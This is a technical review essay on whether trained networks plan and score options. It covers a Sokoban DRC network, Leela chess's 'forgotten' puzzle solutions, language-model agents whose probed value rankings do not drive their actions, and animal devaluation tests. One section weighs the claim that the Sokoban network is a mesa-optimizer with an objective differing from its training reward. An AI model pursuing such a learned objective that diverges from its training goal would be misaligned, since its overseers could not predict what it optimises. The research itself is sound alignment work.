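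So the activation at the fork depends on what lies several squares further along the route, unlike the stored continuation in the knight sacrifice.

### Two routes to one target

The term with $k$ in the update makes directions compete. In one of the team's examples, a box can reach its target equally well by moving down and then right, or right and then down. The input layers start both routes almost immediately, and the "down" and "right" channels are at first about equally active on the box's square, but about four ticks later the "down" channel dominates.

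Within the short-term channels, each direction strengthens itself with an average weight of about 0.5 and suppresses the others with a weight of about 0.2. If nothing else affected them, one round would turn activations $D$ and $R$ into

$$D' = 0.5D - 0.2R, \qquad R' = 0.5R - 0.2D$$

The difference $D - R$ is then multiplied by 0.7 and the sum $D + R$ by 0.3, so the gap relative to the total grows by a factor of 7/3 each round. If "down" starts with 51% of the total and "right" with 49%, the 2% gap grows to 5%, 11%, 25% and 59%, and in the fifth round "right" falls below zero. In the real network, other inputs keep the winner active, but the calculation shows how a small lead can decide the choice. In this level, the lead comes from the weights, which make "down" strengthen itself slightly more than "right" does.

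When the researchers set the weights between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This result is direct evidence that the network compares alternatives. Nobody has found an equivalent mechanism in Leela, even in Cruz's two-line puzzles.

Routes of equal length don't show what determines the network's choice, so the team built a level with a left route of 13 pushes and a right route of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, apparently because it extended in a straight line over its last squares and so reached the target with more activation. When the team left the long route three squares short and the short route two squares short, the network chose the short one.

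Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the network selects a valid route that is close to completion, whatever its total length. In ordinary play, it still usually selects the shorter route, because all routes start growing at about the same time and speed, and the one with fewer squares to fill connects first and suppresses the others.

The DRC's tendency to pick short routes doesn't require a score for length. Similarly, when water floods a maze, the water that takes the shortest path reaches the exit first, although nothing measures the paths. The DRC differs from a flood in that blocked routes lose activation and the winning route suppresses the others.

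### Does the activation work like a value?

In the title of their paper's first version, Taufeeque and colleagues said they had found a "transition model and value function". The abstract was more careful and called the activations "analogous to" a value function. The current version has a different title and compares them with a Q function. This comparison is still loose, but it is better because each activation belongs to a square and a direction together, much as $Q(s,a)$ belongs to a state and an action.

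Compare a network whose designers built value propagation in. Tamar and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, arranged a network's layers so that they carry out value iteration, a standard planning method. On a grid where each action leads to a definite next square, one round of it is

$$V_{k+1}(x) = \max_a\big[\,R(x,a) + \gamma V_k(x'_a)\,\big]$$

with $R$ the reward for action $a$ at square $x$, and $x'_a$ the square it leads to. One set of activations holds a reward for each square and another holds the values. Training fills in the rewards and the transitions, but the designers fixed the cycle of adding reward and taking the maximum.

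Suppose such a network has accurate rewards and must choose between the two unequal routes for the last box. Placing the box earns 1 for the target and 10 for the level, and each step subtracts 0.1. If we ignore discounting and the steps the agent needs to walk round the box, the right-hand route is worth $11 - 0.7 = 10.3$ and the left-hand route $11 - 1.3 = 9.7$. Once the values have spread all the way from the target to the box, taking the maximum selects the right-hand route. The order in which the values arrive doesn't matter, because a better value always replaces a worse one.

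The DRC's activations depart from this in several ways, most obviously by leaving out the cost of each step. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the activations "do not capture plan length at all", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. On boards much larger than those in training, a route's activation fades after 10 to 15 squares, much as a discounted value fades with distance. If it also fades a little on ordinary boards, long routes would score slightly lower. The experiment with 13 and 7 pushes can't rule this out, because it used only one level and the researchers wrote most of each route into memory themselves, which probably overrode any fading.

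However, the fading looks more like a limit on the network's reach than a useful preference. When the team multiplied the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 × 25, whereas before it had failed on anything larger than 15 × 15. Multiplying them by 1.4 on a 40 × 40 board left the network stuck in a loop that it couldn't prune.

The direction in which activation spreads is a bigger problem for the comparison. Value spreads backwards, from outcomes to the choices that lead to them. If the rest of the board is the same, a square next to a target has the same value wherever the box starts. In the DRC, activation also spreads forwards from the box. A square becomes active because a box could arrive there, before any signal has come back from a target. At that stage, the activation marks a possible route but doesn't indicate whether the route is good.

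The path channels also differ from a Q function in how they treat the two equal routes. Both routes have the same true $Q$, so a Q function would still give them equal values after the choice. In the path channels, the activations for the two routes are almost equal at first, and then one rises while the other disappears. By then the activation reflects a decision, so it is more like the output of Leela's policy head than a value.

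Still, the network computes something like a value. Before the choice, the activation at a fork summarises whether each route has so far run into a wall or connected with a target, and how directly. The network compares these summaries, and the result determines where the box goes. Each summary is therefore a score in a weak sense, with a criterion close to "connects to a target soon, without obstruction".

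In this network, the same number represents a route and scores it. The test proposed for Leela is therefore hard to run, because lowering a route's score far enough also deletes the route. An experimenter could only lower the score slightly, so that the network chooses another route but a probe can still detect the original.

### What the value head may be doing

The DRC also has an ordinary value head, which does have to account for the step penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues conjecture that it works by counting the active squares in the path channels. For example, if two boxes remain and the planned path has 30 steps, the remaining reward is $10 + 2 - 3 = 9$, again without discounting. The head could estimate the 3 from the path's length.

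If this account is right, the value head bases its estimate on the plan but doesn't help choose it. It has nothing to count until a route is finished, and by then the competition between directions has already selected one. Its output also doesn't feed back into the layers that build the routes. The network could therefore accurately estimate how much a long route will reduce its reward and still take that route.

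The value head may still have influenced the choice during training, as in AlphaZero. Its estimates helped reward moves that finished levels quickly, which may be why the network learned weights that extend routes fast and in straight lines. If so, the penalty for each step shaped the search procedure without becoming part of any score the procedure uses. But nobody has tested the counting conjecture, and the value head, which processes the hidden layer through 256 intermediate units, could calculate the value in many other ways.

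### The mesa-optimizer claim

Hubinger and colleagues could only speculate about mesa-optimizers in 2019. Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work "answers agentic mesa-optimizer existence in the affirmative". They use "agentic" to distinguish their case from earlier work on transformers that appear to fit a linear regression to the examples in their prompt, which they consider hardly agentic. They cite the network's planning process and learned value function as evidence. They say this function differs from the training reward "in benign ways", since it leaves out the penalty for each step.

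Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires both a search and an explicit objective. The DRC comes close to meeting the first requirement. It keeps alternative routes active, extends them, drops those that fail and selects one of the rest. The alternatives compete square by square and box by box rather than as complete plans, but the definition doesn't obviously require complete plans.

The objective is harder to find. Breadth-first search, an algorithm that explores a maze in all directions at equal speed, stops when it reaches the goal. Its only objective is a yes-or-no test of whether it has arrived, and most computer scientists would still call it a search. If such a test counts as an explicit objective, the DRC has a reasonable claim to be a mesa-optimizer, because the channels that mark the targets serve as the test. If the objective must also rank the plans that pass, the claim looks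 weak. The network chooses between two working routes based on which one connects first and how straight it is, and neither is a represented measure of how good the result will be.

The "benign" difference also matters. The preference for short routes comes from the speed at which routes grow and isn't part of the proposed value function, so someone who inferred the objective from the path channels would miss part of what the network reliably does.

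There is good evidence that the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting points and used an automatic method to label their channels. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar weights for extending routes, and most showed the same competition between directions. In the original network, this competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The researchers compared the structure of the weights in the four new networks but did not repeat the experiments on pruning or on the two routes.

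The explanation of the original network is also incomplete. It doesn't cover how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can change the chosen plan in ways that don't match the best route. Some of the channels the team couldn't interpret seem to matter more on difficult levels, and they could strengthen or weaken a route simply by adding to or subtracting from its activation. These channels might contain a richer evaluation of routes.

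### Evaluation or path-filling

Present evidence suggests that the DRC fills in paths more than it evaluates them. Activation spreads from boxes and targets, walls suppress it, and the network follows the route that connects. Bush and colleagues found that the network still forms routes in levels where they had removed the agent, so nothing could push a box and no route could earn any reward. A network that calculated expected reward accurately would give every route the same value in those levels. However, they are very unlike the training levels, and a learned value estimate could easily be wrong in them.

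Training on Sokoban put little pressure on the network to learn more than this. Every target gives the same reward, so a route that reaches one is nearly always good, and reaching it quickly is nearly always better. Value iteration and a race between spreading routes would predict different choices if the rewards differed. Suppose one target gives a reward of 1 and is 7 pushes away, another gives 3 and is 13 pushes away, and each push carries a penalty of 0.1. The near target then has a net value of 0.3 and the far one 1.7, so value iteration sends the box to the far one. A race between spreading routes sends it to the near one, unless the larger reward somehow makes the far route stronger or faster.

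## When a network's value estimate and its chosen action disagree

When a network rates a move highly and then plays it, the rating may have caused the choice, or some feature of the position may have caused both. Cases where the rating and the choice disagree are more informative. If a network ranks its options correctly and still picks a worse one, the ranking did not determine the choice, and the fourth condition fails in that case.

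Researchers have reported disagreements between value estimate and chosen action in Leela and in language-model agents, but for the Sokoban network such a disagreement is only a possibility. It is hard to show that a network had the better ranking when it chose.

### Reading Leela's move layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues examined what Leela would play if its computation stopped partway through its 15 layers. Each layer adds a correction to the activations and then rescales them. Treating a layer as a single step,

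$$h_\ell = \mathrm{Norm}\bigl(\alpha\,h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\bigr)$$

where $h_\ell$ holds the activations after layer $\ell$, $F_\ell$ is the layer's correction and $\alpha$ is a constant. To read the network at layer 10, the researchers set every later correction to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the ordinary policy head. This is a version of the *logit lens*, a technique that first became popular for language models. Unlike a probe, it has no trained parts of its own, so it can't learn to solve the puzzle itself.

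The policies obtained this way get stronger with depth. The policy is rated 993 at layer 5, 1082 at layer 10, and 1670 at layer 13 (the second to last, since numbering starts at 0). The complete network reaches 2268. Through the middle layers, the ranking of legal moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking, but the probabilities are about as concentrated as they are at the end. So the network mostly reorders the moves as depth increases, rather than just concentrating more probability on the moves it already ranked highly.

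### Solutions that disappear before the output

A *forgotten puzzle* is one where the correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gives each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier moves have been played, so the network can play the rest of the line.

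In one forgotten puzzle, White can sacrifice the queen on c8 and then mate on the back rank. The sacrifice is the top-ranked move at every layer from 3 to 13, and its probability is still 54% at layer 13. The last layer lowers that to 29% and gives 64% to a capture on a7, after which Stockfish evaluates White as more than four pawns behind. This is fairly typical. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaces a check or capture with a quiet move.

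Chance could explain some of these cases. More than a dozen intermediate policies each propose a move. Most of them play weakly, and a weak policy that favors captures and checks will find many sacrifices by accident. The researchers therefore repeated the original look-ahead experiments on forgotten puzzles. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's target square reduced the odds of the correct move by a larger amount than 95% of patches to random squares did.

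They then looked at 2,068 of these puzzles where the correct move still led at layer 13. In head L12H12, they cut the single attention entry that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 entries together. Cutting the matching entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds because the information can take other routes.

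Look-ahead therefore supports many of the forgotten solutions and seems to work much as it does in solved puzzles. But like the original experiments, these results don't show that the network assigns a score to the line it represents.

### How cautious chess displaces the solution

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the reversals to "safety priors". "Safety" here means cautious chess, such as sheltering one's own king and answering the opponent's threats, rather than AI safety.

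To measure caution, they took concepts from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation and asked how much a layer's preferred moves would change each one:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_{m} \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s_m$ is the position after that move, and $c$ is a concept such as own king safety. Suppose a layer gives 60% probability to a quiet move that improves king safety by 50 hundredths of a pawn, and 40% to a sacrifice that lowers it by 30. The layer's preference for king safety is then $0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 30 = 18$. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

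This measure describes the kind of move a layer favors. It doesn't show that the network represents king safety, because a program calculates the concept values from the board after each move.

The steering experiment is better evidence of a cause. For each concept, the researchers found the direction in activation space that most increases the final policy's preference for it, averaged over positions from ordinary games. They then pushed the activations along or against that direction. The most effective push, at layer 13, reduced the weight on countering the opponent's threats. This was a large edit, half the length of a typical activation vector, but random pushes of the same size had much less effect. On 10,000 general puzzles, the layer 13 push raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92%, with 519 newly solved and 129 no longer solved. It also recovered 71.7% of the separate set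 of forgotten puzzles.

That figure probably overstates how many solutions caution was suppressing. In the general set, the same push also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. It had no earlier solution to recover in those puzzles, so part of its effect must come from making the network more likely to choose forceful moves, which tend to be correct in puzzles. The push solved a larger share of the forgotten puzzles in that set, 62.4%, but their correct moves may have ranked higher to begin with.

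The training objective didn't favor caution in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with the original training settings, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. The policy at layer 13 was closer to the resulting training target than the final policy in 77.5% of the puzzles. But such positions are rare in training, and the last layer raises the network's overall rating by about 600 points. Presumably the last layer's caution is right most of the time, and the network also applies it in the exceptions.

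### The win appears only after the move

In the paper, Leela's value head favours the correct move over Leela's own choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. The value head rates only the position it is given, so a program played each of the two moves on the board and ran the whole network on the resulting position. The bare policy chooses its move without these two extra passes, so the figure does not show that the network scores both moves, ranks them correctly and then plays the worse one.

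An appendix to the paper reports that, at the puzzle position, the value head gives an average win probability of only 21.6%, lower than the 36.3% it gives a loss. After the correct move, the win probability rises to 75.6%. In the queen sacrifice, it rises from 12.3% to 100%. Both heads miss the win during the pass that chooses the move, so Sandmann and colleagues say that the two heads don't contradict each other on the same input.

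They also checked whether the value head's estimate matches the moves the policy would play. If it does, it should be close to the average value after each move, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\,V(s_m)$$

with every value taken from the point of view of the player choosing the move. For the win probability, this average comes to 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of it comes from the correct move, which has 16.9% of the probability and then a 75.7% chance of winning, for a contribution of 12.8 percentage points.

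If the value head had access to a score for each line and to the best of those scores, it should have estimated about 76% at the puzzle position. Its training data also supported an estimate near that, because search chose the moves in those games and nearly always solves these puzzles. The low estimate is therefore some evidence that no score for the winning line reached the value head.

A score could still exist earlier in the network. The policy and value heads both read the last layer's output, so that layer might remove an evaluation along with the move it supported. Applying the value head to layer 13 would test this. If the estimate is high there and drops at the last layer, Leela computes something like a score for the position and then suppresses it. If the estimate is already low, the correct move ranked first at layer 13 without a winning evaluation that the value head could read.

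Even a correct value for the current position might not help a network choose its move. In *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026) give a minimal example. An agent on a number line has to reach a goal by stepping left or right. The value of its position depends only on the distance to the goal, so a network that keeps only the distance can compute the value perfectly but can't decide which way to step. In simulated tasks with cubes, Hyeon and colleagues found that policies using features learned for predicting value reached far fewer goals than policies using features learned for choosing actions, even though the value estimates were reliable.

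Action values avoid this problem because the highest one identifies the action to take. If a network had correct action values but chose an action with a lower value, that would be a much clearer case of disagreement.

### Language-model agents that act against a readable ranking

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for such cases in three open language models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B. In their first task, an agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 grid. It sees only the neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists every free square and obstacle it has found so far. The 7-billion-parameter model reached the goal on 12.6% of maps and at some point got stuck alternating between the same two actions on 81.2%.

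The researchers defined the value of a move as

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

where $s_a$ is the square the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path around the known obstacles, treating unseen squares as free. If moving up would leave 3 steps and moving right would leave 5, the values are −3 and −5. A linear probe then had to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer.

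The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the reward ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how well the purchase matches an instruction. No formula gives the value of clicking a product, so the researchers let the model continue 40 times from each click and averaged the final rewards. Here the probe took the activations for two products and predicted which one had the higher average.

They then checked, at the same decisions, whether the probe and the model's own choice were right:

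| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the policy right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

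In the grid, the policy is often wrong when the probe is right, but the reverse almost never happens. The asymmetry is weaker in WebShop, where the policies picked the better product only about half the time. Luo and colleagues call this *value-policy dissociation*. Unlike Leela's 97.0%, measuring it requires no extra pass on a later state, because the probe reads activations that exist before the model acts.

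The exact grid percentages deserve some caution. They count decisions, so an agent caught in a loop may contribute the same mistake many times.

A more basic problem is that the researchers chose the value that the probe reads. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may use a different measure, so they test only whether the probe ranks the moves correctly. But the two measures could rank moves differently too. For example, an agent that preferred to explore unseen squares would look mistaken whenever exploring took it off the shortest known path. The frequent loops make that preference unlikely, but they don't show that the agent values short paths.

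### Two ways to push on a value

If the model uses the values that the probe reads, changing them should change its choice. Luo and colleagues first tried an edit based directly on the probe. In the grid, this was the smallest change to the activations that would shift the probe's output by the desired amount. It had little effect on the choice at any layer, and the equivalent edit in WebShop also had little effect.

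Their alternative, *Natural Value Transport*, starts from pairs of cases in which the values differ. In the grid, the two prompts differ in whether one square is free or an obstacle. In WebShop, each pair consists of two products available at the same point. The researchers fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the difference in activations from the difference in values,

$$\Delta h \approx B\,\Delta v$$

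and used $B$ to turn a desired change in value into an edit.

The two methods can give very different edits even when the probe is perfect. For example, suppose a model has two activations, $h_1 = v + 3n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is unrelated to it. The ideal probe computes $h_1 - 3h_2$, which cancels $n$ and leaves $v$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.1 to $h_1$ and subtracts 0.3 from $h_2$. But when $v$ itself rises by 1, $h_1$ rises by 1 and $h_2$ stays the same. A later layer that reads $h_1$ would respond ten times as strongly to the natural change, although the probe's output rises by 1 in both cases.

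A weak response to the probe's direction is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't use the value. The size of the edit also matters. When the researchers scaled the probe's edit up to the size of the natural one, it shifted choices at some layers, but without a consistent pattern across tasks. The natural edit worked more reliably, especially in late layers. Neither random edits nor edits with scrambled training pairs or coordinates consistently reproduced its pattern.

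The natural edit also has a weakness, because it changes whatever else tends to change with the value. Marking a square as an obstacle alters the model's map as well as its distances, and Luo and colleagues say they don't assume that only value information changes. The edit might make the model act as if a square were blocked. Its choice would then follow from the altered map, and the experiment would give little evidence about whether the model uses a score to choose.

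The researchers also used the probe to identify the better action while the agents were acting, and the natural edit to push the model towards it. Success on 100 grid maps rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the largest. Average WebShop rewards rose by 0.03 to 0.09. Some of the improvement in the grid may have come from the program replacing moves into known obstacles or off the board with the probe's best valid move.

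Even so, the gains are much smaller than the probe's accuracy would allow. The probe identified the best move in about 98% of the smallest model's decisions, so an agent that always followed it should reach the goal far more often than 30% of the time. Most of the information that can be decoded with the probe still doesn't determine which move the model chooses.

### Inferring the value from the agent's own moves

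Researchers can also infer a value from an agent's moves instead of choosing one in advance, as Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, again GPT-OSS-20B, crosses a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It sees the entire grid and writes out its reasoning before each move.

They looked for a function $g$, linear in the model's activations, that gives high values to the states the agent tends to move into:

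$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{g(s_b)}}$$

Separate probes read from the activations a probability distribution $q$ over the states the agent might be in. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the agent gives up by choosing $a$ over the best single move under $q$:

$$R = \max_b \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(s_b)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(s_a)\bigr]$$

If the best move has an expected value of 1.2 and the agent picks one with a value of 0.9, the gap is 0.3. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes became less accurate about the agent's location after reasoning, so a more accurate representation of the grid can't easily explain the improvement.

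The inferred values fit too poorly to support much more than that. On states held out from training, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. A value function that predicts the moves better will tend to produce a smaller gap, whatever happens inside the model. The researchers also fitted a separate function for each condition, and the two may not use the same scale.

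In a separate grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted the same kind of function to the agent's moves and to those of an optimal planner. The fits predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves and 96.0% of the planner's. They take the difference to mean that the activations contain a cleaner optimal ordering than the agent's behaviour shows. But in the main experiment, each state has 8,640 activations and only 142 states are possible, so a linear function can give each state almost any value. The high score may only mean that the activations identify the state and that the planner's moves follow a regular pattern.

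Three simple mistakes are easier to interpret. In each, the agent tried to walk into a wall, although the model correctly answered a separate question by saying that the way was blocked. But answering took another pass, so, as with Leela's 97.0%, the information might not have been available when the agent chose its action.

In Okcu and colleagues' experiments, changing the written reasoning affected the model's choice far more than editing its activations did. They interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. The second choice then became the leading one every time when the model's eventual move had a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. The researchers could read how decided the model was from the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens. But adding a direction associated with a particular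 move to those activations produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, as often as a random direction did. They note that the model may still use this information, even though these edits failed to control the move.

### Unused, outvoted or built by the probe

When Leela misses the correct move, the best explanation is that its habits override a solution it has found. The correct move often ranks first until the last layer, look-ahead demonstrably supports it in many puzzles, and pushing against the network's caution restores it. However, this solution is a preference for a move, and nobody has shown that the preference comes from a score for the line of play. The low value estimate at the puzzle position is some evidence against such a score.

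Language-model agents can also favour one direction over others. In an experiment by Okcu and colleagues, when the agent ended up moving right, it had given that move an average probability of 66% before any reasoning, compared with only 14% for the eventual move when it went up or down. Such a bias could easily outweigh a weak preference for a shorter path.

The agents may also compute a ranking and never use it, much as two of Ma and Rui's language models carried rhyme information at the line break that had almost no effect there. The success of the natural edit suggests that the agents do use the ranking, if that edit really changes a value. Raising the score in close decisions should show whether it is unused or just outweighed by habits. If it is outweighed, a small increase should be enough to flip a choice between two nearly equal moves, and a larger one should flip a choice with a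 clear favourite. If it is unused, no increase within the normal range should change either choice.

Both accounts assume that the model has ranked the moves, but the probe might be doing the ranking itself, using a map the model merely copied from the prompt. Luo and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the known map with at least 96% of squares correct. Another probe could predict the distance to the goal from every open square, even those far from the agent. They interpret this as a value map of the whole grid, but it could also be general geometry that a probe can use to work out distances. WebShop raises a similar doubt, since a product that matches the instruction tends to earn a high reward. The probe could be detecting that match, which is a fact about the current page, even if the model hasn't predicted what the click leads to.

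The model's layers contribute something. In the grid, the probe beats a rule that counts steps and ignores obstacles, even where the agent needs a detour. Predictions of the distance map also improve considerably in the middle and later layers. But Luo and colleagues compared their value probes with simple rules, not with probes on an untrained model or probes for a control quantity.

A suitable control would train the probe on the same activations to predict distances to an arbitrary square that isn't the goal. If the probe does just as well, the activations contain the layout of the grid, and the "value" comes from the target the researchers chose for the probe. If it does much worse, the model computes distances to the goal in particular, and its failure to act on them would be a real case of a value estimate that doesn't determine the action.

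## Testing whether the criterion is a goal by changing what is rewarded

A score can cause a network's choices and still be only a label that the network has learned for each option separately. The fifth condition rules this out by requiring the network's behaviour to change with the criterion. Psychologists developed a test of this kind for animals, to find out whether a rat presses a lever because it expects food and wants it, or only because pressing was rewarded before.

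### Outcome devaluation in animals

The psychologist Edward Tolman held the first view, and Edward Thorndike held the second. Drummond and Niv (2024) credit Robert Rescorla, Ruth Colwill, Tony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine with pointing out that the two views lead to contradictory predictions. If Tolman is right, the rat should press less when it no longer wants the food or when pressing no longer produces it.

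*Outcome devaluation* tests the first prediction. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical experiment. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. Finally, the rats get the lever back, but pressing it delivers no pellets, so they can't learn during the test that pressing now leads to food they don't want.

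An animal that has just eaten might press less because it is full, whatever the lever produces. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a control for this, in which mice spent 45 minutes before the test eating either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had worked for than after eating the other.

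After moderate training, rats press less for devalued food, but after extensive training they press as much as before. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum learn the task fairly normally but never develop the habit, and damage to the prelimbic cortex removes the sensitivity even after moderate training. Ordinary performance therefore doesn't show which process controls the behavior.

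Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain has a planner and a store of learned values, and uses whichever is more certain. The planner makes better use of limited experience, but each step of planning adds error, so the stored values become more certain after long training on a simple task. The analogy with the brain doesn't settle what to expect from a network. The Sokoban network trained for 2 billion steps, which might favour stored values, but chess and Sokoban are much more complex than pressing a lever, and in rats, complexity favours planning.

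### Three ways to compute a value

In reinforcement learning, the habitual system corresponds to *cached values*. It stores one number for each state or action and corrects it after every step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\delta$ is the prediction error and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. The stored number reflects how much reward followed, but not which outcome provided it.

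A *model-based* system stores what each action leads to, $P(s'|s,a)$, and the immediate reward, $R(s,a)$. It computes values when it needs them by chaining these facts together:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, examine a system between these two, the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. Let $r$ be the list of rewards in all states, and $T$ the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the current policy. *Reward Bases* derives the representation by regrouping the terms of the ordinary value function:

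$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \dots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots)\,r = M r$$

Each entry $M_{xy}$ is the expected number of visits to state $y$ after the agent starts in $x$, with later visits counting for less. The system stores $M$ separately from the rewards $r$. To evaluate a state, it multiplies the expected visits to each state by that state's reward and adds up the results, without simulating any steps.

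Suppose the left corridor leads to room A, worth 1, and the right corridor leads to room B, worth 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the cached values are 1 for going left and 0.5 for going right. The successor representation predicts one visit to A and none to B after going left, so it computes $1 \times 1 + 0 \times 0.5 = 1$. For going right, it computes $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. The model-based system gets the same values by following each corridor to its end, so all three systems go left.

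An experimenter now places the agent directly in room A, where it finds the reward gone. The cached value of going left is still 1, because the agent hasn't walked there from the start since the change. An agent using the successor representation sets A's reward to 0, so left is now worth 0 and right 0.5, and it goes right. A model-based agent also goes right.

Next, the experimenter restores A's reward and swaps the far ends of the corridors. The agent begins halfway down each corridor, so it learns where the corridors now lead but never walks there from the start. The model-based system updates where each corridor leads and goes right. The successor representation updates its predictions for the halfway points, but it still predicts that going left from the start leads to A, so it goes left and gets 0.5 instead of 1.

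| Change | Best choice | Cached values | Successor representation | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| A worth 0 | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Corridors swapped | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Both changes | Left | Left | Right | Left |

With both changes, the cached system makes the right choice by luck, while the successor representation makes the wrong one even though it correctly assigns no value to A. Researchers therefore need to test the changes separately.

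*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes almost the same experiment with people. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. The researchers then swapped either the rewards or the third stimuli and had participants choose between the starting points. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that Momennejad and colleagues found that people had difficulty with changed transitions, as the successor representation predicts.

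The successor representation can also fail when only a reward changes, because $M$ depends on the current policy. Suppose the left corridor has an empty side room that the agent has learned to walk past. If a reward of 5 appears there, the expected number of visits is still 0, so the reward adds $0 \times 5 = 0$ to the value of going left.

Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that a system stores its predictions separately from what the outcomes are worth, but it doesn't show that the system searches. The successor representation arguably meets all five conditions, since it represents future states as expected visits, scores them and chooses by the scores. But it can't work out a new route from the start when the corridors change. Researchers have to change the routes as well as the rewards to detect that ability.

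### Devaluation for trained agents

Unlike a rat, a trained network usually doesn't keep learning during the experiment. If its weights are fixed and it receives no reward signal, changing the reward can't affect its behaviour, whether or not it has a goal. To run the test, researchers have to train the network a little more or edit its internals.

The first approach is that of van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, where LoCA stands for "local change adaptation". An agent learns a task with two end points, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. The researchers then cut the first reward to 1 and train the agent only in a small area around that end point, which it can't leave. Finally, they start it between the two and measure how much more training it needs before it heads for the other end point:

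$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $f_i$ is the share of test runs that reach the better end point at the $i$-th check, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between checks. An agent that switches immediately has a regret of 0. With checks every 1,000 steps and shares of 0, 0.5 and then 1, the regret is 1,500.

In a small grid world, a model-based agent with thorough planning had a regret of 0, even when it learned its model slowly. Q-learning, which caches action values, had a regret of about 39,500. Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for a method that caches values. That is surprisingly high for an agent that runs an explicit search over a learned model. The researchers suspect that the parts of MuZero that depend on its earlier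 policy raised its regret, such as the value estimates its search relies on wherever it stops.

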